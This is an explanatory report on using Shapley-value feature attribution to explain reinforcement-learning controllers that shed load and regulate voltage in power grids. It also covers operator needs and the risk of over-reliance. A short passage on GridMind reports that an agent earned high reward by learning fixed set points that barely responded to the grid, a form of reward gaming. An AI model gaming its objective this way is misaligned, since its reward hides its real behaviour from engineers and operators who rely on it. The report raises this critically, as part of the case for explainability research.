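# Explaining Learned Load-Shedding and Voltage-Control Decisions in Power Grids with Feature Attribution

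## How learned controllers shed load and regulate voltage

An electric power grid works only while two quantities stay close to their nominal values: the frequency of the alternating current, which is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, and the voltage, which varies from place to place. Grid operators protect voltage in two ways. In normal operation they regulate it, adjusting transformers, capacitors and generators to keep it within limits everywhere. In an emergency they may shed load, deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to do both jobs. Such a network turns hundreds of measurements into a command in a fraction of a second, but nobody can read the reason for the command from its weights. Feature attribution methods aim to explain the command by scoring each measurement's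 contribution to it, often using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. The meaning of the scores depends on the controller's measurements, the actions available to it and the reward used in training.

### Voltage after a fault

A fault is usually a short circuit, caused for example by lightning striking a line. A very large current flows to the fault and causes a large voltage drop in the lines and transformers it passes through, so voltage collapses near the fault and sags over a wide area around it. Protective relays detect the current and trip circuit breakers, normally within about a tenth of a second, and voltage should then recover quickly.

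Voltage may not recover promptly after a fault in a region full of air conditioners. The compressor motors in household units stall when voltage dips, even briefly. A stalled motor stays connected and draws several times its normal current, much of it as reactive power, the part of alternating power that delivers no net energy but strongly affects voltage. Thousands of stalled motors can hold voltage down for several seconds after the fault has cleared, until their own protection disconnects them. Engineers call this fault-induced delayed voltage recovery. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) set out to control it in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they note that many US utilities have experienced it.

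They judge a recovery against a criterion from the planning rules of Exelon, a US utility company. After the breakers clear the fault, voltage must return to at least 0.8 per unit (p.u., the fraction of nominal voltage) within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. For training, they added a floor of 0.7 p.u. during the first 0.33 seconds. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat that floor as part of the criterion.

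The existing defence against low voltage is the undervoltage relay, which monitors the voltage at its own substation and disconnects a fixed portion of the load if voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. If that does not help, it disconnects another portion. It acts fast but does not communicate with relays at other substations, so together they may disconnect more customers than necessary. Underfrequency relays similarly disconnect predefined blocks of customers when frequency falls because demand exceeds generation, for instance after a large power plant fails. *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) studies a 60 Hz system in which these relays act below 59.5 Hz. Justin and Paternain point out that the size of the block does not depend on the size of the disturbance. The relays therefore shed too much or too little load,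 and sometimes shed it in areas that did not need it.

### Voltage in normal operation

Voltage regulation is mostly slower than load shedding. Voltage falls along a line as demand grows, and it rises where rooftop solar panels produce more than the neighbourhood consumes and power flows backwards. Operators correct it with tap changers, which alter a transformer's ratio in steps; capacitor banks, which supply reactive power; and the voltage set points of generators. On large grids these controls form a hierarchy. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) gives response times of several seconds for the regulator on each generator, several minutes for zone control, and 15 minutes to several hours for optimisation across zones.

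Switching wears out mechanical devices, so operators limit how often they switch them. Zhang, Faria da Silva and colleagues, in *Distributed Online Voltage Control in Distribution Network*, set these devices once an hour and use small generators on the local network to correct momentary voltage deviations. Inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, have no moving contacts and can change their reactive power almost at once. *A two timescale voltage control framework* uses conventional optimisation to schedule tap changers and capacitor banks, and learned controllers to run the inverters between those scheduling updates. In simulations on a 33-bus network (a bus is a node where lines, generators or customers connect), this cut the average voltage deviation by more than half in very changeable weather.

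A person could read an explanation of a new generator set point before approving it. But a controller must shed load within a second and a half, so a person can only read the explanation afterwards or during testing.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. At each step the controller, or agent, receives a state *s*, which is a list of measurements, and issues an action *a*. The simulator returns the next state and a number, the reward *r*. Training changes the policy, the function from measurements to actions, so as to increase the discounted sum of rewards

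$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where *T* is the last step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Huang and colleagues built their load-shedding agent on a modified IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test model of a grid. The agent can shed load at buses 4, 7 and 18, where air-conditioner motors make up half of the load. Every tenth of a second, it receives the voltages on both sides of the transformers at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18, and the fraction of load still connected at each of the three controlled buses. Its state holds the ten latest readings of these eleven quantities, because a single reading can't show whether voltage is rising or falling. At each step, the agent chooses whether to disconnect 20% of the initial load at each controlled bus, which gives it eight possible actions. An attribution for one decision is a list of 110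 scores, ten for each of the eleven quantities.

The reward puts the designers' aims into a formula:

$$r = -\,260\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots) \;-\; 150\,(p_4 + p_7 + p_{18}) \;-\; 3u$$

Here each *d* is how far one bus's voltage falls below the voltage that the recovery criterion requires at that moment, or zero if the bus meets or exceeds the requirement. Each *p* is the load shed at one of the three controlled buses, and *u* penalises an order to shed load that is already gone. The numbers 260, 150 and 3 are the weights on these terms. One second after the fault clears, the requirement is 0.9 p.u., so a bus at 0.85 p.u. lowers the reward by 260 × 0.05 = 13 points per step. If any bus is still below 0.95 p.u. more than four seconds after the fault clears, the reward is −1000 instead.

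Huang and colleagues chose the weights by hand, using simulations of random actions to find a rough range and then trying several combinations. These weights also affect any explanation of the agent's estimates. If an attribution gives a voltage a score of 20, that score is in points on a scale that combines low voltage and lost load using these weights, rather than in volts or megawatts.

Training took 1.2 million steps, or 21 hours on one workstation, with short circuits of up to 0.08 seconds at three buses. The test set had 960 scenarios with different loads, fault locations and fault durations, and 462 of them required load shedding. In 92.22% of those 462, the agent earned a higher reward than undervoltage relays. Huang and colleagues also compared it with model predictive control, which simulates the grid ahead and optimises the action. The agent did better in 57.22% of cases where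 the optimiser had the right parameters for the air conditioners, and in 90.56% where two of those parameters were off by 10%. The agent needed 0.13 seconds of computation on average, compared with 23.73 seconds for model predictive control. Both comparisons of performance use the reward the agent was trained on. The relays were not tuned to that reward, which probably explains some of the agent's margin over them.

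In one test case, after a fault at bus 3 under heavy load, the relays disconnected 60% of the load at bus 4, about 120 MW, and voltage had still not recovered three seconds later. In the same case, the agent shed no load at bus 4, and voltage at all three buses met the criterion. An attribution should show which measurements led the agent to leave that load connected.

The choice of inputs changes what an attribution score means. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar agent whose inputs are distances from the voltage recovery criterion instead of the voltages themselves. A score for one of these inputs would refer to a voltage being 0.05 p.u. too low for that moment, rather than to a voltage of 0.85 p.u. Their reward also has no weights. It is negative while voltages fall short of the criterion and otherwise equals the percentage of load still connected. To speed up training, they mixed in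 recorded actions of ordinary undervoltage relays, which they consider outdated and conservative but safe.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a voltage-control agent trained for the high-voltage grid of Zhangjiagang, a city in Jiangsu, China. The grid has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. Every five minutes, the agent receives a single snapshot of voltages, phase angles and line power flows, some 300 to 500 numbers in all. It then outputs a voltage set point for each plant on a continuous scale, such as 0.9 to 1.1 p.u. Its goals are to keep every bus voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u., keep every line within its rating, and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5%. The reward is negative while any voltage or flow is out of bounds and clearly positive once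 losses fall.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. In 1,019 of them, at least one voltage was out of bounds. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Average losses fell by 3.64%. The team retrained the agent twice a week during this period. It also seems to have duplicated the snapshots before splitting them at random into training and test sets. If so, the same operating state can occur in both sets. The results are good evidence that the agent handled ordinary conditions that winter, but weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

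### Q-networks and actor-critic methods

The load-shedding agent of Huang and colleagues is a Q-network. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the network's estimate of the discounted sum of rewards that will follow if the controller takes action *a* in state *s* and the best available actions after that. The 110 inputs pass through two hidden layers of 256 units each to eight outputs, one Q-value for every combination of buses, and the controller takes the action with the highest. Training uses what happened next. If action *a* earned reward *r* and led to state *s′*, the estimate should have been close to

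$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

and the algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between *y* and Q(s, a). The hat marks an older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, which keeps the target from shifting at every step.

This design scores every action, including those the controller rejects, so an analyst can ask which measurements put "shed at bus 7" ahead of "shed nothing". However, the number of outputs doubles with each additional bus, and continuous commands must first be divided into discrete steps. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reduced the possible generator voltage set points to 625 fixed options so that a Q-network could choose among them.

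An actor-critic method avoids the list of options by training two kinds of network. The actor maps the state directly to the action, for example to five set points. The critic estimates the Q-value of that action in that state, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise this estimate. The controller uses only the actor in operation.

Two variants recur in grid research. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) the actor gives one definite action for each state, and random noise during training makes it try others. In soft actor-critic (SAC), the method behind the Zhangjiagang agent, the actor gives a probability distribution over actions, and training maximises

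$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big)\right]$$

where H, the entropy, measures how spread out the distribution is and α sets how much that counts. The extra term rewards the actor for continuing to explore. On a 200-bus model, Shi and colleagues found that DDPG learned faster than a Q-network and adapted better when lines were out of service, though it needed more computation and more careful tuning.

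Some load-shedding controllers choose actions with an actor instead of a Q-network. Justin and Paternain, for example, use soft actor-critic (SAC) to choose the buses at which to shed 5% of the load, and repeat the step until frequency is within limits. The controller's design limits what an attribution can explain. An actor that outputs a voltage set point of 1.03 p.u. does not also produce a score for 1.01. An attribution can divide either the 1.03 or the critic's Q-value among the inputs, but the Q-value estimates how good the action is, so attributing it does not explain how the actor chose that action.

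### Why learn a controller, and what counts against it

Engineers set relay thresholds and emergency procedures in advance, based on studies of a few typical or worst cases, but grids with much wind and solar power increasingly depart from those cases. *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), where most of Huang's team worked, describes operators at the time looking up the closest scenario in a notebook or spreadsheet and applying its procedure. Operators could not keep up with a 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, which unfolded in 11 minutes and cut off about 2.7 million customers. Optimisation can tailor a response to the moment, but it needs an accurate model of the grid, and 23.73 seconds is far too long when voltage has to recover within 1.5 seconds. A trained network can respond faster because it has done most of its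 computing beforehand.

The case is less pressing for voltage regulation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), human operators still did most of this work on transmission grids, and learned controllers did not yet consistently beat conventional methods in experiments on models of up to 500 buses.

The same paper shows why opacity matters by re-examining GridMind, an earlier voltage agent that seemed successful because it earned high rewards with very few actions by the end of training. GridMind had learned two sets of generator set points that worked in every scenario, so it had little need to respond to the state of the grid. Shi and colleagues report a milder case. Without a reward for restraint, their agent moved all 17 of its tap-changing transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests, and the number fell once they rewarded it for leaving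 equipment alone. An engineer can predict a relay's behaviour from its settings, but cannot easily predict a network's behaviour from its weights, of which a network of the size described above has about 96,000. The network's total reward also does not show whether it learned a sound rule or fixed settings that happened to work.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* that learned control usually cannot guarantee the safety of the system it acts on. Constrained and verified controllers try to provide that guarantee. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports that most learned approaches to voltage regulation still lack an explicit safety mechanism during training, and warns that utilities deploying them risk unsafe voltages and strained equipment.

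### Where learned controllers run

Diao and colleagues installed their learned voltage-control software in the control centre of Jiangsu's grid company in November 2019. It exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the operators' central software. They also reported that a pilot was under way in which an agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone.

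The most recent detailed account, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems*, describes a similar prototype on a server in the control centre of a Chinese provincial grid, again with live data every five minutes. Its voltage tests used about 9,000 recorded operating states, 6,000 of them for training. On the rest, the agent removed every voltage violation in at most two rounds of commands, whose effects were calculated by energy management software. The developers write that they tested the agent on top of the existing automatic voltage control, and that a power-flow calculation checks each action before it is implemented. It is unclear whether any of the agent's set points were ever sent to a generator. On this evidence, a learned controller has worked with live measurements from a real grid but has not been shown to control one.

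Outside China, the published work stops at an earlier stage. Most of Shi's team worked for ISO New England, which operates that region's grid. In 2024 they called practical deployment "nascent". Despite their paper's title, they ran their own tests on grid models, the largest of which was a model of New England simplified to about 1,200 buses. *A Data-Driven Voltage Control Strategy for Distribution Grids With Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) deals with an actual local network with a tap changer, three capacitor banks and solar panels, but validates its strategy on a laboratory test bed.

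For load shedding, there is not even a control-room prototype. The agents of Huang, Zhang and Justin all ran in simulation, as did a later PNNL controller that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested on a 300-bus model in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*. PNNL came closest to a utility in a project with PacifiCorp, which supplies electricity in the western United States. The final report, PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2024), gives improvements over current industrial practice of about 20% in response time and 70% in tripped generator output. Both figures come from an evaluation with PacifiCorp's models and data, and the 70% concerns generators, not customers. None of these works reports a learned controller that disconnected a real customer, but the PacifiCorp results date from July 2024,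 and utilities may have tried one since.

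## What operators, engineers and safety assessors need explained

People ask for an explanation of a controller's decision on four occasions. Before installation, engineers and safety assessors decide whether to approve the controller and its settings. In the control room, an operator accepts or rejects the controller's recommended action. If the controller acts by itself, the operator only supervises it. After a disturbance, analysts work out what the controller did and whether it should have. The same decision may need a different explanation on each occasion, because these people have different amounts of time and use the explanation differently.

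### Who asks, and how long they have

An assessor deciding whether to approve a controller can take weeks and needs to understand the policy as a whole, but attributions explain single decisions. Each decision by Huang and colleagues' load-shedding agent yields 110 scores, so one decision from each of the 462 test scenarios that required shedding would yield 50,820. The assessor needs a summary of these scores, plus the cases that depart from it. Such a summary might have revealed that the voltage agent GridMind hardly reacted to the grid, because every input's score is zero when the output does not change with the inputs.

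Engineers and regulators may also need to know more about the algorithm than operators do. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (2025), Mussi, Metelli and colleagues argue that policy-makers and technical staff may have to understand how an algorithm's configuration and training affect the whole system. They suggest that operators may not need to understand the algorithm at all as long as its actions are safe. The paper is a perspective, not a user study, but some of its authors work for the French and Dutch transmission operators, RTE and TenneT. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), however, argues that operators need the assumptions and computational path behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Neither paper supports its position with findings from control rooms.

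An operator must decide on a recommendation by a deadline, which Mussi and colleagues call the "Last Time To Decide". It is the time by which the action must have worked, minus the time the action takes. For example, an operator must relieve an overloaded line before it heats up so much that it disconnects automatically. A human cannot approve load shedding in time, because voltage must recover within 1.5 seconds and the operator would have at most that long to decide, even if disconnecting the load took no time.

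People need far longer than the 1.5 seconds the voltage criterion allows. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had an engineer with control-room experience solve grid problems in a simulated control room at PNNL. He had to find each problem, choose a remedy and carry it out, which took about ten minutes per trial, or about 400 times the limit. The comparison is crude because he did more than make a decision, but no reasonable correction would bring a human decision under 1.5 seconds. Operators can therefore read an explanation of a load-shedding command only after the event is over.

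Slow voltage control can give operators time to consider an explanation before approving an action. The Zhangjiagang agent's five-minute cycle is long enough to read a short explanation, and an hourly schedule for tap changers also allows time to ask questions. Inverters act too fast for operators to approve each action, so operators can only supervise them.

Supervisors need a different kind of information. Mussi and colleagues distinguish explanation, which covers why a system acted, from transparency, which shows its present status. Before any fault, someone supervising a load-shedding controller would want to know whether it is active, how much load it can still disconnect, and whether the grid resembles the conditions it was trained for, so that they could switch it off or change its settings. Railways are already exploring a similar arrangement, in which an automatic system reschedules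 trains and supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. People in this role soon become less vigilant, tire, and lose skills they no longer use. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far such oversight is feasible.

After the event, analysts again have time to compute an attribution, provided that someone stored the measurements and the exact version of the neural network that acted on them. Operators need the result too. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, a vision paper from RTE, that operators remain responsible for the grid and must therefore understand a tool well enough to give explanations themselves. A list of 110 scores is not enough for an operator who has to tell a city why it lost power.

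### What grid operators look for

The best evidence on grid operators comes from two studies at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Both concern congestion, meaning overloaded lines or other equipment. They show which information operators use when a computer proposes an action, but neither tested feature attribution.

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It proposes ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours, using optimisation rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. Each completed 11 small tasks in the control room, and four of the operators had no difficulty. Three then worked freely on larger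 tasks while the researchers recorded what they did.

The recordings follow one pattern. The operators first looked at the forecast for the grid if nobody acted, found the hours with overloads, and checked which equipment was overloaded and by how much. Then they looked at the same information for the strategies that GridOptions proposed. Last, they opened a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions, though they sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the actions. Nearly all of this information is about what will be overloaded if nobody acts and what will be overloaded after each possible action, and a feature attribution contains neither. However, the tool showed little else, so the recordings do not prove that operators have no use for other information. In a questionnaire, the eight operators differed in how much transparency they wanted.

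Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked what operators need at different times before a problem. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked; the account of the sessions does not say how many took part. Their decisions depended on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast, both of which decrease as the problem approaches. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but the forecasts disagree, so it is too early to commit to a plan. Within the day, they weigh cost against risk and prepare several plans to adopt in stages. In real time, the problem is clear, and they want one plan that works.

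Koster and colleagues used this finding to propose three ways for operators and software to work together. The proposals still need testing, but the finding is relevant to voltage control. Control on a five-minute cycle is real-time work, so an operator would probably want confirmation that a new set point removes the violation, and at most a short reason for it. Feature attribution would give each of the Zhangjiagang agent's set points 300 to 500 scores, one for each input. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind this work, describes control rooms where operators already struggle with the volume of data and have to collect it from scattered systems.

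In the PNNL experiment, an engineer often disregarded advice from ACAT, a tool that uses a neural network to recommend a sequence of control actions. He solved every scenario once with the tool and once without it, on different days. He was slightly faster without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. In five of the six scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the written operating procedures. He said that its recommendations departed from common practice and that they named buses by number, whereas operators know substations by name. Both reasons matter for any explanation, and an attribution that gives a score to "bus 7" would have the second problem.

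The experiment tested an early prototype with one participant, so it provides little evidence about whether such tools help. One experienced user is enough to reveal the naming problem, though, so the experiment is better evidence of that. Wenskovitch and colleagues also conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should consider improving the recommendations as well.

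T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports on a 2026 panel of managers from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company. Erin Henley of Duquesne Light put repeatability above accuracy because repeatable results give field staff confidence. Matthew Rogers of Dominion wanted AI inside the mapping and asset-management systems his staff already use. They were discussing equipment inspection rather than grid control, and the moderator co-founded Buzz Solutions, a vendor. Still, a manager who shares Henley's priority would expect the same grid state to produce the same explanation each time. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists regulatory compliance and continuous improvement of its AI systems among the benefits of explainable AI, though its case study is on load forecasting.

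### How plant operators read importance scores

Evidence on importance scores themselves comes from other industries. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) showed them to eight control-room operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. A neural network predicted copper recovery at the mine. At the mill, it predicted the Kappa number, a measure of how well pulping is going. A dashboard displayed the prediction, its past precision, the importance of each sensor, and the sensor readings. The researchers ran the tests on site but in a separate room, because experimenting on the live process would have been unsafe.

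Most participants did not understand the table of importance scores at first glance. It helped them decide where to look, because they went to the sensors with high scores first, but they had trouble interpreting the scores. Participants who knew little about AI often assumed that an important input caused the predicted change. Pulp-mill operators could not see why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. At the mine, some inputs, such as a code for the day of the month, did not fit the operators' understanding of the process. Other participants understood the table but disagreed with its scores for which sensors mattered.

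Attribution scores for a load-shedding agent would be easy to misread in the same ways. The agent's inputs include earlier voltages at a bus where it must decide whether to shed load, much as earlier Kappa values helped to forecast Kappa. They also include the fraction of load still connected, which depends on the agent's previous actions. Suppose the voltage at bus 7 gets the highest score in a decision to disconnect load there. The score shows that the network's output depended strongly on that voltage. An analyst looking for the cause of the disturbance could easily mistake it for evidence that bus 7 was the cause, when the disturbance may have begun with a short circuit many kilometres away.

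Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough for these operators. This finding carries over only partly to load shedding and voltage control, because the models only made forecasts and the scores came from weights inside the forecasting network, not from Shapley values. Participants also saw all the explanations at once, so the study does not show how useful each would have been alone. But the operators had trouble understanding what a score means, and they would have the same trouble with a screen of Shapley values.

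The study was part of a larger European project, EXPLAIN, whose guidebook is *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*. The guidebook covers mines, pulp mills and power plants, but not grid operation. Operators in its tests found an overview of sensor trends more useful than a list of models. They valued comparisons with similar past situations and what had worked then, although old and new curves on one graph could confuse them. The guidebook suggests letting operators explore the outcomes of different actions when the situation is not urgent. It also recommends showing how uncertain a forecast is, but participants varied in how well they understood the uncertainty band. In the earlier study, some had mistaken ranges showing past precision for the limits they should keep the process within.

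### Five questions an explanation must answer

The guidebook advises designers to phrase users' needs as questions they might ask. For a grid controller, the evidence supports five such questions, and feature attribution can answer only some of them.

| Question | Where the need comes from | Can an attribution answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action and not another? | Grid operators, who compared strategies | Yes, if the controller scores every action; otherwise only in part |
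| Why now? | Grid operators, whose choices changed with the time available; plant operators, who followed trends | In part, by comparing two moments |
| What happens next? | Grid operators, who checked overloads under each strategy | No |
| How sure is the controller? | Grid operators, who allowed for forecast uncertainty; plant operators | No |
| When should a person override it? | Arguments about grid control rooms, not observed behaviour | No, though it can give a warning sign |

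The first question suits a Q-network best, because an analyst can attribute the difference between the Q-values of two actions to the input features. If an actor outputs a set point of 1.03 p.u., attribution can explain why that differs from its output for the baseline inputs. To explain why the output is 1.03 rather than 1.01, the analyst must find a suitable baseline for which the actor outputs 1.01.

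The question "Why now?" is about what changed. One way to answer it is to use the grid state a tenth of a second earlier as the baseline and attribute the change in the controller's output since then. If the controller disconnects load at this step but did not at the last one, the attribution scores show which new readings account for the change, but not whether waiting one more step would have been better.

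That requires a simulation, as do questions about what happens next in general. A Q-value is a kind of forecast, but nobody can use that single number to work out the voltage at bus 7 two seconds later. The TenneT operators looked at predicted overloads one by one. An operator approving a voltage set point would similarly need to see the expected voltage at each bus, with and without the change.

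The controller's certainty also has to be calculated separately. A Q-value comes without a margin of error, and an attribution divides it among the inputs in the same way whether it is right or wrong. Soft actor-critic produces a range of possible actions, but training deliberately widens that range, so its width is a poor measure of uncertainty.

To decide whether to override, the operator uses the other answers and information the controller may not have, such as whether a crew is working on a line. An attribution can help in one situation, when most of the score falls on a sensor the operator knows is faulty. The operator then has good reason to distrust the action, but the action can also be wrong when all faulty sensors have low scores.

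Mussi and colleagues recommend choosing information that the operator does not already see. If the screen shows a plan, the explanation should give the plan's goals, trade-offs or practical constraints. By that rule, a list of influential voltages is a weak explanation for an operator who already has those voltages on the screen. The operator cannot see how much low voltage the controller would allow to keep customers connected, a trade-off that its designers set with the weights in the reward.

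### Over-reliance, and the replies to it

An explanation should help people reject bad advice, but it may also make bad advice more persuasive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Measuring either requires knowing what a person would have decided without the advice, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares people's decisions before and after they see it. Someone who abandons a correct decision because of incorrect advice has over-relied on the advice, while someone who keeps an incorrect decision despite correct advice has relied too much on themselves. If the first decision and the advice agree, the comparison can't show whether the person relied on the advice.

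Neither the GridOptions study nor the PNNL experiment measured this. Average trust in AI tools among TenneT's eight operators was 69.2 out of 100, and the three who rated usability gave GridOptions 91.7. But the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so these scores don't show whether operators would notice a bad recommendation or follow it. With automatic load shedding, the measure does not apply during the event, because nobody makes a first decision. The risk there is that an assessor might approve a controller beforehand because its attributions look sensible.

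The sessions at the mine and the pulp mill show most directly how an explanation can mislead. The model only made forecasts, but most participants thought that it adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the result, and a few believed that it could act on the process directly. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues warn that an operator with that belief might become passive and leave the process to the machine. They cite earlier research in which people with high expectations of a system over-relied on it, but they did not observe this passivity in their own sessions. The EXPLAIN Project also found that operators often do not distinguish a model from its explanation, so a convincing explanation could make a wrong output seem credible.

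Researchers have warned about overreliance among grid operators but have not measured it. Marot and colleagues expect persuasive recommendations to make operators rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic consequences when the system fails. Mussi and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which an operator trusts the recommendations, neglects to relieve a congested line by hand, and lets the failure spread. However, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a paper whose title states that explanations "can reduce overreliance", so the effect probably depends on the explanation and the task.

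One response is to show operators several options instead of a single recommendation. GridOptions does this, giving evidence for and against each option and leaving both the choice and the action to the operator. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), say that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The claim is plausible because operators have to think about options to compare them, but it remains untested without a trial that includes bad options. A learned voltage controller could similarly show its two best actions, with the measurements that count for and against each, but this would help only where an operator has time to choose.

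Another reply, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues take from Marot's work, is to warn the operator when confidence in the assistant's action is low, early enough for the operator to step in. This suits slow voltage control. During a voltage collapse the warning would come too late, so a load-shedding controller would have to hand over automatically to conventional relays. In both cases the designers need a trustworthy measure of confidence, which feature attribution does not provide.

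Mussi and colleagues object to simple explanations because these require blind trust. They would let operators explore how the system behaves and find where it fails, though they admit there is little evidence on how more transparency affects response time, workload or situational awareness. Marot and colleagues want operators to keep solving problems by hand in regular training. A training simulator could combine the two ideas by having operators commit to a decision during a replayed fault before they see the controller's action and its attribution. The controller should be wrong in some of the replays. The simulator would then record operators' first decisions, which they never get to make when load is shed in real time, and so make it possible to measure whether the attribution helps them catch the error.

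## Computing a feature attribution for a control decision

An analyst has to make four choices before software can score a controller's measurements: which output of the network to explain, which baseline to compare it with, what to substitute for an absent measurement, and how to approximate a sum that is usually too long to compute. Each choice changes the scores, and some can reverse their signs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. An attribution of one load-shedding command belongs to the last group. It is also post hoc, so an analyst can compute it for a controller that somebody else trained.

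### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among the players who produced it. To apply the rule to a grid controller, the analyst treats the measurements as players and one output of the network as the payoff. Let *F* be the set of all measurements, and let *v*(*C*) be the output when the controller knows only the measurements in a subset *C*, or coalition. The Shapley value of measurement *i* is then

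$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

The difference in the large brackets is the marginal contribution of *i*, which is the change in the controller's output when *i* is added to the measurements in *C*. The sum runs over every coalition *C* that excludes *i*. The fraction weights each coalition by the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*, where |*C*| is the number of measurements in *C* and |*F*| is the total number. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when *i* is added, taken over every order in which the measurements could be added one at a time.

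*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds two. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can pass one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The value depends on how often a player changes the outcome, not on the player's size, so a voltage slightly below its limit can score as high as one far below it.

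Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following properties. A measurement that never changes the output scores zero, and two measurements that always change it by the same amount get the same score. If one output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs, a property known as linearity. Finally, the scores add up:

$$\sum_{i \in F} \phi_i(v) = v(F) - v(\varnothing)$$

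Here *v*(*F*) is the controller's actual output, and *v*(∅) is the baseline output it would give without any of the measurements. The Shapley scores sum to exactly the difference between the two, so they can explain an output only relative to a baseline.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a controller can either shed load at one bus or wait. Its three inputs are the voltages A and B at two neighbouring buses and the time T since the fault. The output to explain is Q(shed) minus Q(wait), so the controller sheds load when the output is positive. The example assumes the following coalition values.

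| Known inputs | none | A | B | T | A, B | A, T | B, T | A, B, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(shed) − Q(wait) | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Without any information the controller would prefer to wait, by 2 points. With all three inputs it prefers to shed, by 4. The attribution has to divide the difference of 6. Voltage A can join four coalitions:

| Known before A | Change when A joins | Weight | Product |
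|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| T | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| B and T | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The products sum to 2.17, which is A's score. B changes the output exactly as A does, so its score is also 2.17. The same calculation gives T a score of 1.67. Before rounding, the three scores add up to 6.

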